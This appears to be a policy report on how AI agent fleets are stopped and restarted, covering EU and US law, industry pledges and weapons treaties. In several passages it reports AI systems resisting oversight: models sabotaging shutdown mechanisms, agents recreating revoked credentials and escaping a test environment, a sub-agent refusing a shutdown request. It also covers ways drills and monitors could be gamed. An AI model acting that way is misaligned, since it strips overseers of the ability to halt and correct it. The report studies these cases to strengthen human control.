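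A fault in the coordinator could also stop the whole fleet at once. Reviewing 1,200 agents one by one would take 14 people nearly six hours, so they would need a way to restart many agents together once they understood the cause. With the whole business waiting, they would be under pressure to say they understood it before they did.

Having a person decide when to restart a system guarantees little on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet again a day after staff resumed testing. It is safer to wait for evidence that the cause of the problem is gone, as with the 737 MAX, than to rely on someone's approval.

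### When stopping causes the harm

In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The hand brakes he applied weren't enough to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes powered by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez uses the case to show that rules for stopping a machine must also cover the condition the stop leaves it in.

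Chemical plants have the same problem. Cutting the power in the middle of a reaction can cause the explosion the stop was meant to prevent, so plants shut down in a planned order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

Stopping an agent while it is moving a customer database could leave the records split between the old database and the new one, and stopping an agent that keeps a server running could take the service down. The operator can let certain agents finish a short closing procedure, such as restoring the old database, before they lose access. People should write that procedure in advance and give it a strict time limit. Otherwise a faulty agent could delay a stop by claiming that it needed to finish, much as a teammate in Claude Code can refuse its lead agent's request to shut down.

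### Authority that exists only on paper

People often don't use an emergency stop when they have one. According to Perez, pilots break off the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches, though the rules require it. A man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 died ten days later. Riders had walked past him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator.

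Perez also analysed 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Two language models classified the incidents, and the true share could be lower because faults that somebody stopped early may never have been reported. For harms such as fraud and deepfakes, the reason was often that somebody had the means to intervene but no clear authority. For physical harms and AI agents, there was usually no technical way to stop the system.

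An operator can therefore give supervisors complete authority and still have no effective way to stop an agent. Knight's technicians had no instructions for using their authority, and the Zurich controller lacked the information and help he needed. Legal scholars call a person in this position a "liability sponge", because they absorb the blame without control. The operator should run drills in which supervisors stop agents that are running, and measure how long stopping them takes. It could also make stopping the default when people are unsure, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

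### Where the analogies fail

A railway brake only has to overcome a train's weight and speed, but a system for stopping an AI agent may also have to work when the agent acts to avoid being stopped. Perez describes experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the developer's standing instructions instead of the user's message. In a separate test with realistic, harmless-looking tasks, resistance was much less common, at about 16%. Neither figure shows how often agents resist in ordinary use.

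Safety systems in other industries face human attackers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down. The malware was exposed when it accidentally triggered a shutdown. Engineers can separate such controllers from outsiders, but in a fleet of AI agents, the attacker may be one of the agents, and it may have legitimate access to many of the same systems as its coordinator.

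Agents can also be too willing to stop. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. If anyone can stop an agent, as anyone can stop an escalator, an attacker can too. An operator has to verify who is giving the order without making the stop slow to use.

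A model can act only through ordinary software that holds its passwords and carries out its commands. The operator can disable that software without the model's cooperation, so a stop outside the agent is far more dependable than an instruction to obey. Such a stop can still fail, as when OpenAI's agents created new credentials after staff revoked the old ones.

The machines that halt trading, trains and reactors also differ from an AI coordinator because most of them compare a measurement with a limit that people set in advance. They don't have to work out what a trader or driver intended, and engineers can test them at every value that matters. Their record is a good argument for giving agent fleets similar limits on things like spending, deletions or network access. A cap of 20 deletions outside the test folder would have stopped the agent in the billing records within seconds, without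 any AI judgement.

Fixed limits work less well when an agent goes wrong gradually, through steps that each look reasonable. Encouragingly for automatic halts, a simple monitor in one study that Perez cites detected about 95% of violations, on average between three and four steps before they happened. But recognising a new kind of harm may require a coordinator that understands the agent's task, and the older industries have little experience of letting a machine with that much discretion stop another.

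## Does the law require that a human hold the power to stop?

The law mostly doesn't require this. Traders and pilots work under detailed rules about who may stop or override what, but few laws set similar rules for AI agents. Some laws require a way to stop an AI system, and the European Union's AI Act also requires that a person be able to use it. None of the laws and bills described below would prevent an operator from also letting a coordinator halt agents.

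A law could impose three different duties on an operator:

- to keep a working means of stopping its agents, whoever or whatever uses it;
- to make sure that a person can use it;
- to make sure that only a person can use it.

If the AI coordinator of the fifty coding agents can halt the one that is deleting billing records, the company has met a duty to keep a working stop. If the engineer also has a stop button, the company has met a duty to make sure a person can stop the agent. Human-only correction would be compulsory only if the law reserved the stop to people, in which case the company would have to take the halt command away from the coordinator.

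### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

The provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must build this stop. The deployer, usually the operator of the agents, must assign competent people to oversee the system. It must also suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Perez points out that no public authority has any power over the button, and that the Act doesn't define a safe state.

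Article 14(4)(e) does not prevent an operator from letting a coordinator halt agents first, as long as the human overseer can halt them too. Making the coordinator's decision final would break the rule, because the overseer could not interrupt an agent that the coordinator had decided to keep running. Letting people stop agents only in cases the coordinator referred to them would also break it.

The Act is less clear about restarts. Recital 73, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, calls for constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and for an overseer who can decide "if, when and how to intervene". This suggests that a coordinator shouldn't be able to restart an agent that the overseer has just stopped, at least if the coordinator counts as part of the same system. But Article 14(4)(e) doesn't mention restarts, and recitals only guide how a law is interpreted.

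Article 14 won't apply to many agents. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, and eight areas of use, including the administration of justice and access to education. An agent that tidies up a code base would normally fall outside it, even if the agent can destroy billing records. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, so armed forces have to rely on rules like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

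Operators do not have to comply with the high-risk duties yet, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Once the duties apply, they may not slow delegation much. In the fleet of 1,200 agents, keeping one overseer with a stop button on duty around the clock would cost about $420,000 a year, compared with $5.9 million for people to handle every case. The Act doesn't specify how many agents a person may supervise, though a regulator might object that one person can't properly oversee 1,200. An operator under competitive pressure therefore has a cheap way to keep a person formally in charge while the coordinator does nearly all the stopping.

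### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Only seven contain a binding power to order a halt, a binding duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the capacity for one. Of those seven, only three apply to an AI system in operation: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four mostly apply to a service or its use. In California, for instance, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content, but the model keeps running for everyone else.

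The table compares the most relevant laws with three American proposals.

| Law or proposal | Requires a working stop | Requires that a person can use it | Reserves it to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | In effect, because companies must shut down at an agency's request unless they have good cause not to | No | No |
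| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | In effect, because agencies can require a suspension | No | No |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services | In effect, because providers must limit or stop a service that faces a major security threat | No | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Yes, for the largest AI companies | No | No |
| California's S.B. 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes, for the largest models | No | No |
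| California's PAUSE Act (not enacted) | Yes, for companion chatbots | Only to end a pause | Only the decision to end a pause |

Laws in South Korea, Vietnam and China let officials order a stop, so people outside the company have some authority. But none of these laws requires the company to have a person carry out the order, or to let its own staff overrule a coordinator.

The PAUSE Act came closest to reserving a power for people. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Software could have started the pause, but only a person could have ended it. EU trading rules similarly let a system shut off a trading strategy but leave the restart to staff. But the PAUSE Act's moderator would have worked for the company, so outsiders would have had no say.

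Other US laws often require only reporting. California's S.B. 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar rule. Neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt a model. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 recommends controls and audits but doesn't mention halting a system. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

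The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't make up for what the law leaves out. Perez found that they provide for delaying development or withholding a release, but not for halting a model that is already running.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a federal department order an AI company to stop a model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It went to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and had not become law by early October.

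The draft that Lieu's office posted covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would therefore not cover an operator that runs 1,200 agents only for its own work, but it might cover the company that supplies the operator's model.

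The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down. It doesn't specify who or what inside the company must decide to take these steps. An AI coordinator could decide, as long as the company also obeyed the government's orders.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue such an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding something from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that neither developer nor operator intended. Perez criticises the bill for requiring a completed incident instead of letting the department act against imminent harm. But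 sabotage and concealment themselves count as incidents, so the department wouldn't always have to wait for damage.

It is unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have counted. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested. But the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had broken out of theirs. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the exclusion probably wasn't written with that case in mind.

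A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its activity data, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify its compliance through an audit, an inspection or the activity data. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. These rules would make it hard for a company to delay a necessary stop, but a mistaken one could easily last a week.

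### How the government stopped Claude Fable 5

The US government has already caused an AI model to be withdrawn without a law made for that purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, except that classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

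Three days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

The government pointed to a way to bypass the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar capabilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

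The episode shows that officials can stop a model quickly when they have some legal power over the company. But export law was poorly suited to stopping a model. The directive affected American users only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign ones. A company that could separate them might have kept the model running in the United States, where a faulty agent could do just as much damage.

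The stop was also very broad. Any agent that depended on Fable 5 would have lost its model, whether or not anything was wrong with the agent, and some may have left work half done. The government didn't publish the directive, so outsiders couldn't tell what Anthropic had to prove before the model could return.

### The case against compulsory stops

The main objection to giving governments this power is the disruption it can cause. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the Kill Switch Act raises concerns about business continuity. Companies that build their operations around one model could lose those operations because of an incident somewhere else. The bill partly addresses this. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it wrote its rules, and could require AI companies to be able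 to switch customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

False stops could be very expensive. Suppose 1,000 operators rely on a model, and each loses $50,000 for every day without it. A 19-day stop, as long as the withdrawal of Fable 5, would cost them $950 million. If there were a 1% chance that the danger was real, the stop would be worthwhile only if the disaster it might prevent would cost more than $95 billion. A one-day stop would cost $50 million, so the threshold would be $5 billion. This invented example supports short, narrow stops more than it supports having no power to stop, since a government could renew a one-day order if the evidence grew stronger.

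Another problem is that no single party controls a whole agent. Perez lists six places where someone might intervene, often controlled by different companies: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. If the model's supplier stopped the deleting agent from producing new output, deletion commands the agent had already sent might still go through. If a cloud company shut down the server running the agent's program, the program might start again elsewhere.

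A law that binds only one of these companies may therefore fail to stop the agent. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, the chips or the power supply. The AI Act links providers and deployers mainly by requiring them to notify one another and the authorities. A provider may have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, and an agent acting every 5 seconds could take about 259,000 actions in that time. The deployer has to suspend a risky system sooner, but it may not know about the risk or control everything that keeps the system running.

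The Act may also place the duty on a company that is less able to stop the system than its original provider. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially changes it becomes its legal provider and takes on the main duties. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information.

Perez still sees a role for government. He proposes that each company controlling one of these places keep a working stop mechanism, and that an oversight agency be able to issue emergency orders to cloud companies and others when serious harm is imminent. Each order would need authentication and would have to name the activity to stop, limit the disruption to other users, expire quickly unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting.

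These proposals reduce the burden of a compulsory stop, but they don't justify letting only people stop agents. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than people did, and such a law would have barred it from acting on them. Lawmakers who want to preserve human authority could let software stop agents but allow only people to restart them, as railways and nuclear plants do.

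Requiring human oversight may also make a system look safer than it is. Perez cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that the policies made the algorithms seem legitimate by relying on checks that people can't perform.

### Was the stop missing, or did nobody use it?

Perez's incident study began with 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately classified each one. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. These figures are from the study's 4 October 2026 version, and earlier press accounts may reflect the first version.

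Of the 241 stops, 76 were the companies' own decisions, 58 came from government agencies, 41 from courts, and 34 from platforms or cloud providers. Only 32 came from an automatic cutoff inside the system.

The classification is uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Their agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez settled their disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance and his own judgement. He also checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five, so a classification can be wrong even when the models agree.

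The database is also biased towards failures, because it contains only publicly reported incidents.

Perez divided the 972 incidents into those in which a stop was available but unused and those in which a stop was possible but missing. It was missing in 632. In 506 of those, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or require their use. In the other 126, somebody would have had to build the technology. The number of legal gaps is large partly because a rule classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

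For agentic systems, the pattern was the opposite, with the technical means missing in 30 cases and legal authority in five. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents, so they offer little support for a law requiring operators to build a stop for a fleet of coding agents.

Unused stops were a more common problem than missing ones. Perez's figures imply that 82 agentic incidents ended without the agent being stopped, and that in 47 of them a stop was available but nobody used it. That 47 may be too high, because his two models disagreed most about whether a stop was missing or unused, and his rules counted many of the disputed cases as unused. But if it is even roughly right, many of these failures would still happen if the law only required operators to install a stop. Regulators would also need to check whether anybody can and does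 use it.

### Checking whether human control is real

The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control, which would provide some of the evidence needed to check how well human supervisors catch faulty agents. The Kill Switch Act would allow inspections, but only to verify that a company had obeyed an order. Neither sets a minimum standard for how many faulty agents supervisors must catch, or how quickly.

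A regulator could start by checking whether the reviewers have enough time. Suppose the operator of the 1,200 agents claims that two people review all 150 cases an hour. Together they have 120 minutes of working time, or 48 seconds per case. If a proper review takes 4 minutes, they can't be properly reviewing every case. To check this, the regulator would need only the staff roster, the number of cases and a few timed reviews.

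Response times can give more evidence of whether supervisors read the cases they approve. Someone who approves 100 cases in a row in three seconds each, all with pages of logs, probably isn't reading the logs. People who read carefully should also take longer over complicated cases than over simple ones. But a careful supervisor may decide quickly when 50 alarms share a cause they have already identified, and a long response time may only mean that the case sat open on the screen.

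Approval rates are even easier to misread, since most requests may be harmless, as they were in Claude Code. The regulator could get a better measure by taking the agents later found to be faulty and checking how many of them a supervisor had seen and allowed to continue.

The logs of human decisions are incomplete if the coordinator chooses which cases people see, so a regulator should also randomly sample the cases that the coordinator settled alone. It should look for agents that ran again without human approval after a person had stopped them. The operator would have to store these records where neither the agents nor the coordinator could change them.

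Drills can show what supervisors would do in an emergency. In one kind of drill, the regulator tells a supervisor to stop a particular agent and measures how long the agent keeps acting. This tests whether the stop works, including on any sub-agents and on credentials the agent has created for itself. In another, the regulator plants a harmless fault without warning, such as an agent that starts deleting worthless copies of billing records, and checks whether anyone notices.

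A few planted faults are enough to expose very weak supervision. If supervisors caught only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, they would have about a one in 400 chance of catching three in a row. Proving that supervision is good takes many more drills. A regulator would need 59 without a miss to show with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than 5% of faults of a given kind.

Operators might also prepare for the drills instead of improving everyday supervision. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and behave differently during them, and an operator could bring in extra staff when it expected an inspection. The regulator should choose when to hold the drills, including nights and weekends, and vary the faults. It should also tell the coordinator to ignore some of the faults. Otherwise the coordinator may halt the agent before anyone can react,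 and the drill won't test the people who are supposed to be in control.

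## Could companies or states keep humans in charge of stopping by agreement?

Operators that want to keep people in charge could promise one another to do so, without waiting for a law. For the promise to survive the temptation to break it, an agreement needs:

- a defined act that every member gives up;
- a way for the others to notice when a member does it anyway;
- a cost for the member that does;
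- enough members that outsiders can't take the market, or gain a military advantage, by doing what the members have given up.

An agreement to "keep humans in charge" would be too vague, because an operator with one supervisor and a stop button for 1,200 agents could claim to comply. A clearer rule, modelled on those for railways and nuclear plants, would let software halt an agent but not block a person's stop order or restart an agent that has stopped.

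An operator's logs could reveal breaches of this rule if they record who approved each restart and an auditor can trust them. If software secretly approved 1% of restarts, an auditor who checked 300 restarts at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that software approved. The fleet of 1,200 agents produces that many restarts in two hours.

The penalty has to be larger when breaches are harder to catch. In the two-firm game, a firm that bore half the harm gained $1 million a year if it delegated and the other firm did not. If auditors caught one breach in four, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to outweigh that gain.

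Each member of an agreement loses more business as more firms leave it, so every departure gives the others more reason to leave. For example, if each outsider in a market of ten firms takes a total of $3 million of business a year from the members, one outsider costs each of the nine members about $330,000 a year. Five outsiders cost each of the five remaining members $3 million a year.

### What have AI companies promised?

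In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", where "frontier" means the most capable AI models. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem that no company can slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

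The employees can't bind their employers, so the statement isn't an agreement. It also concerns how fast companies develop AI, and an operator could slow its research while still letting software make every decision about its running agents.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that AI companies first give outside evaluators lasting access like employees have, then coordinate with other companies in democratic countries, and finally seek coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, but they would have no power to stop an agent.

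Companies could still let evaluators see their internal settings, which would show who is able to restart their agents. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI soon did the same, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has granted the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

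Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to the government, while an AI company may choose and pay its own evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile commentary, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much income at stake has a reason not to report an embarrassing breach.

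In November, Amodei proposed principles for a law. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), authorities could block a model's public release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable. That comes closest to the power to stop running agents, since blocking internal use would shut down a company's own agents. But such a law would give the power to officials, and it wouldn't settle whether a coordinator could overrule the company's staff.

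Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable. The rule is well defined, and evaluators with enough access could check whether Anthropic follows it. A rule on restarting agents could be just as exact.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with more members but less precise duties. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a commitment to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies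 also endorsed controls under which "any issues are promptly identified and resolved". Resolving an issue would sometimes mean halting an agent, but the accord does not specify who or what should do it.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't name a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), stresses that the commitments are voluntary, and Trump called the approach "self-policing".

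| Promise | Defined act | Who could notice a breach | Cost of a breach | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | None | Nobody | None | Employees, not companies |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly defined: access like an employee's | The evaluators | Reputation | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Using a new model to make its successor more capable | Evaluators with enough access | Reputation | Anthropic |
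| White House accord | Loosely defined controls and audits | The company's auditor and board | Reputation | Six companies |

Reputation may matter more than it seems to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always took more interest in the practice. This kind of competition encourages companies to adopt safeguards rather than drop them, but it works only for practices that recruits and customers know about.

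### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. It removed that commitment in February 2026, and under the new policy it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic made a similar argument in a June essay, quoted at length in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Anthropic wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Several well-resourced companies in more than one country would have to stop, and each would need to be able to check that the others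 had. They would also have to agree on "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates".

These reasons fit the middle case of the two-firm game, in which each firm prefers joint restraint but gains by abandoning it alone. A company that simply wanted to keep selling would also give these reasons. An appeal to all AI developers at once also failed. Felstead recalls that in 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause large training runs for six months, and no developer did.

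But Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model on its own, from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready. So although competition made Anthropic unwilling to bind itself in advance, the company was still willing to slow down.

Companies would give up less by promising to keep people in charge of restarting agents than by promising to pause. The operator of the 1,200 agents would give up about $5 million a year, while a developer that pauses may lose its lead. But the promise about restarts would be easier to break without being noticed, because customers can see whether a company is still releasing models but not who approves its restarts.

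### Would competition law allow it?

Rival companies can break the law by agreeing to restrain themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors make a bare agreement to limit output, courts usually condemn it without considering their reasons. Felstead warns that a joint pause in AI development could count as such an agreement. Safety may also be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public.

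An agreement about who may stop and restart agents would probably be legally safer, because each company could still sell as much as it liked. But a rule that one person may supervise no more than 100 agents would raise every member's costs and might limit what it could sell, so a court could treat it as a limit on output. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court would see a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

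A working agreement needs commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties, but these make the legal problem worse. Felstead points out that a plaintiff would use them to prove that rivals had made an anticompetitive deal. Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

One way to reduce the risk is Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model fails. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor instead of an agreement with its rivals. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back the others. Similarly, each operator of AI agents could promise a common auditor that only people would approve restarts. An operator that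 broke this promise would face a penalty, but its breach need not restrict anyone else.

Companies can also ask the government for clearance, but Just Security reports that the process often takes months. Amodei wants a limited antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that it would strengthen the largest firms. That worry is reasonable here too, because round-the-clock supervisors cost far more per agent in a small fleet. If Congress required human control of restarts, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because companies wouldn't be conspiring by obeying the law, but they would also no longer need the agreement.

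### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Antitrust law doesn't constrain states, but they have found it hard to agree on anything binding. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

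After talks that ran through the last night, negotiators agreed on a weaker mandate. It gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement, though the secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier.

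The result is a little better than at the previous review conference in 2021, when Russian and US opposition sent the subject back to experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Governments now have a deadline and the task of drafting something, but, as Tan notes, nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Most of the public argument is about weapons that choose and attack targets. A treaty could resolve that and still not address whether software may ignore an order to call off an attack, although China's 2022 paper did list the inability to end an attack as a feature of an unacceptable weapon.

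According to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Ukraine was among the countries that supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one. Ukraine's defence relies heavily on drones, so its position suggests that a military advantage doesn't always rule out an agreement, at least if the enemy would have to accept the same limits.

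InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention, where no state could use the consensus rule to block them. Campaigners suggested this in 2021, citing the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which willing states adopted first and then pressed on others. But such a treaty can lose members if major powers stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 five European members bordering Russia decided to leave because of the threat it poses. A treaty on stopping autonomous weapons would face the same problem if it bound Poland but not Russia.

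### A setting that inspectors can't see

Even if states agreed that software may never overrule a person's order to call off an attack, a drone that complied could have the same body, engine, radio and computer chip as one that didn't. The compliant drone would always turn back when it received a recall order, while the other would run a program that first judges whether the order makes sense and may carry on regardless. The only difference would be a software setting, which the drone's owner could change in seconds.

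Watching the drones in battle wouldn't show whether people could still stop them, either. If a drone kept going after a recall order, outsiders couldn't tell, because the order would be encrypted. The owner could also blame jamming, often truthfully.

Earlier arms treaties mostly avoided this problem by limiting things that one side could observe from a distance, whereas satellite images cannot show who is able to recall a drone. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives two examples of such treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests, which were much harder to detect. The SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count.

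Inspectors could check the drones' software, and they wouldn't need to check the whole fleet. If one drone in ten had the forbidden setting, checking 20 at random would find at least one 88% of the time. A bigger obstacle is that an owner with an hour's warning could reset every drone and change the settings back after the inspectors left. Inspectors could instead launch a drone on a test range and order it to return, though its software might detect the range and obey the order only there. A government also has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors away from the code, since an enemy could exploit what it reveals.

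Logs would allow checks after an attack. Each armed force could record every recall order and the weapon's response, then give the other side a short code computed from the record. If a dispute arose later, the force would disclose the relevant entries, and altered entries would not match the code. A government therefore couldn't rewrite the record undetected, and it wouldn't have to reveal all its operations at once. But it would still control what goes into the record. An attack drone also usually destroys its own recorder when it explodes, and it can't transmit its last entries if jamming cuts the link, which is when its software would have the most freedom.

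States could also limit features that inspectors can count or measure, such as the number of drones on a launcher, their range or their battery life. If a supervisor can check 12 targets in two minutes, as in the earlier example, a limit of 12 drones per launcher would at least make it possible for one person to watch each launch. A limit on battery life would restrict how long the drones can operate, as the time limits that commanders can set before launch do, but inspectors could measure it.

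Such limits reduce both the harm a forbidden setting can do and the advantage it brings. But they restrain a force that keeps people in charge just as much as one that doesn't, so a force that relies on large swarms will probably refuse them. Small drones are easy to hide in a warehouse, and a mechanic can fit a bigger battery in minutes.

An agreement to keep humans in charge of stopping AI agents is easier to verify at companies than in armed forces. Companies' agents run on servers that keep logs, auditors can work on site, and courts can order companies to hand over their records. Auditors can also return without notice, which few armies would permit.

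### Why was the nuclear promise easier to make?

In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement wasn't a treaty and included no inspections or penalties. It concerned the decision to start an attack. US nuclear missiles can't be recalled once launched, so neither a person nor a machine could stop them later. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review had gone somewhat further, committing the United States to keeping a human involved in carrying out presidential decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

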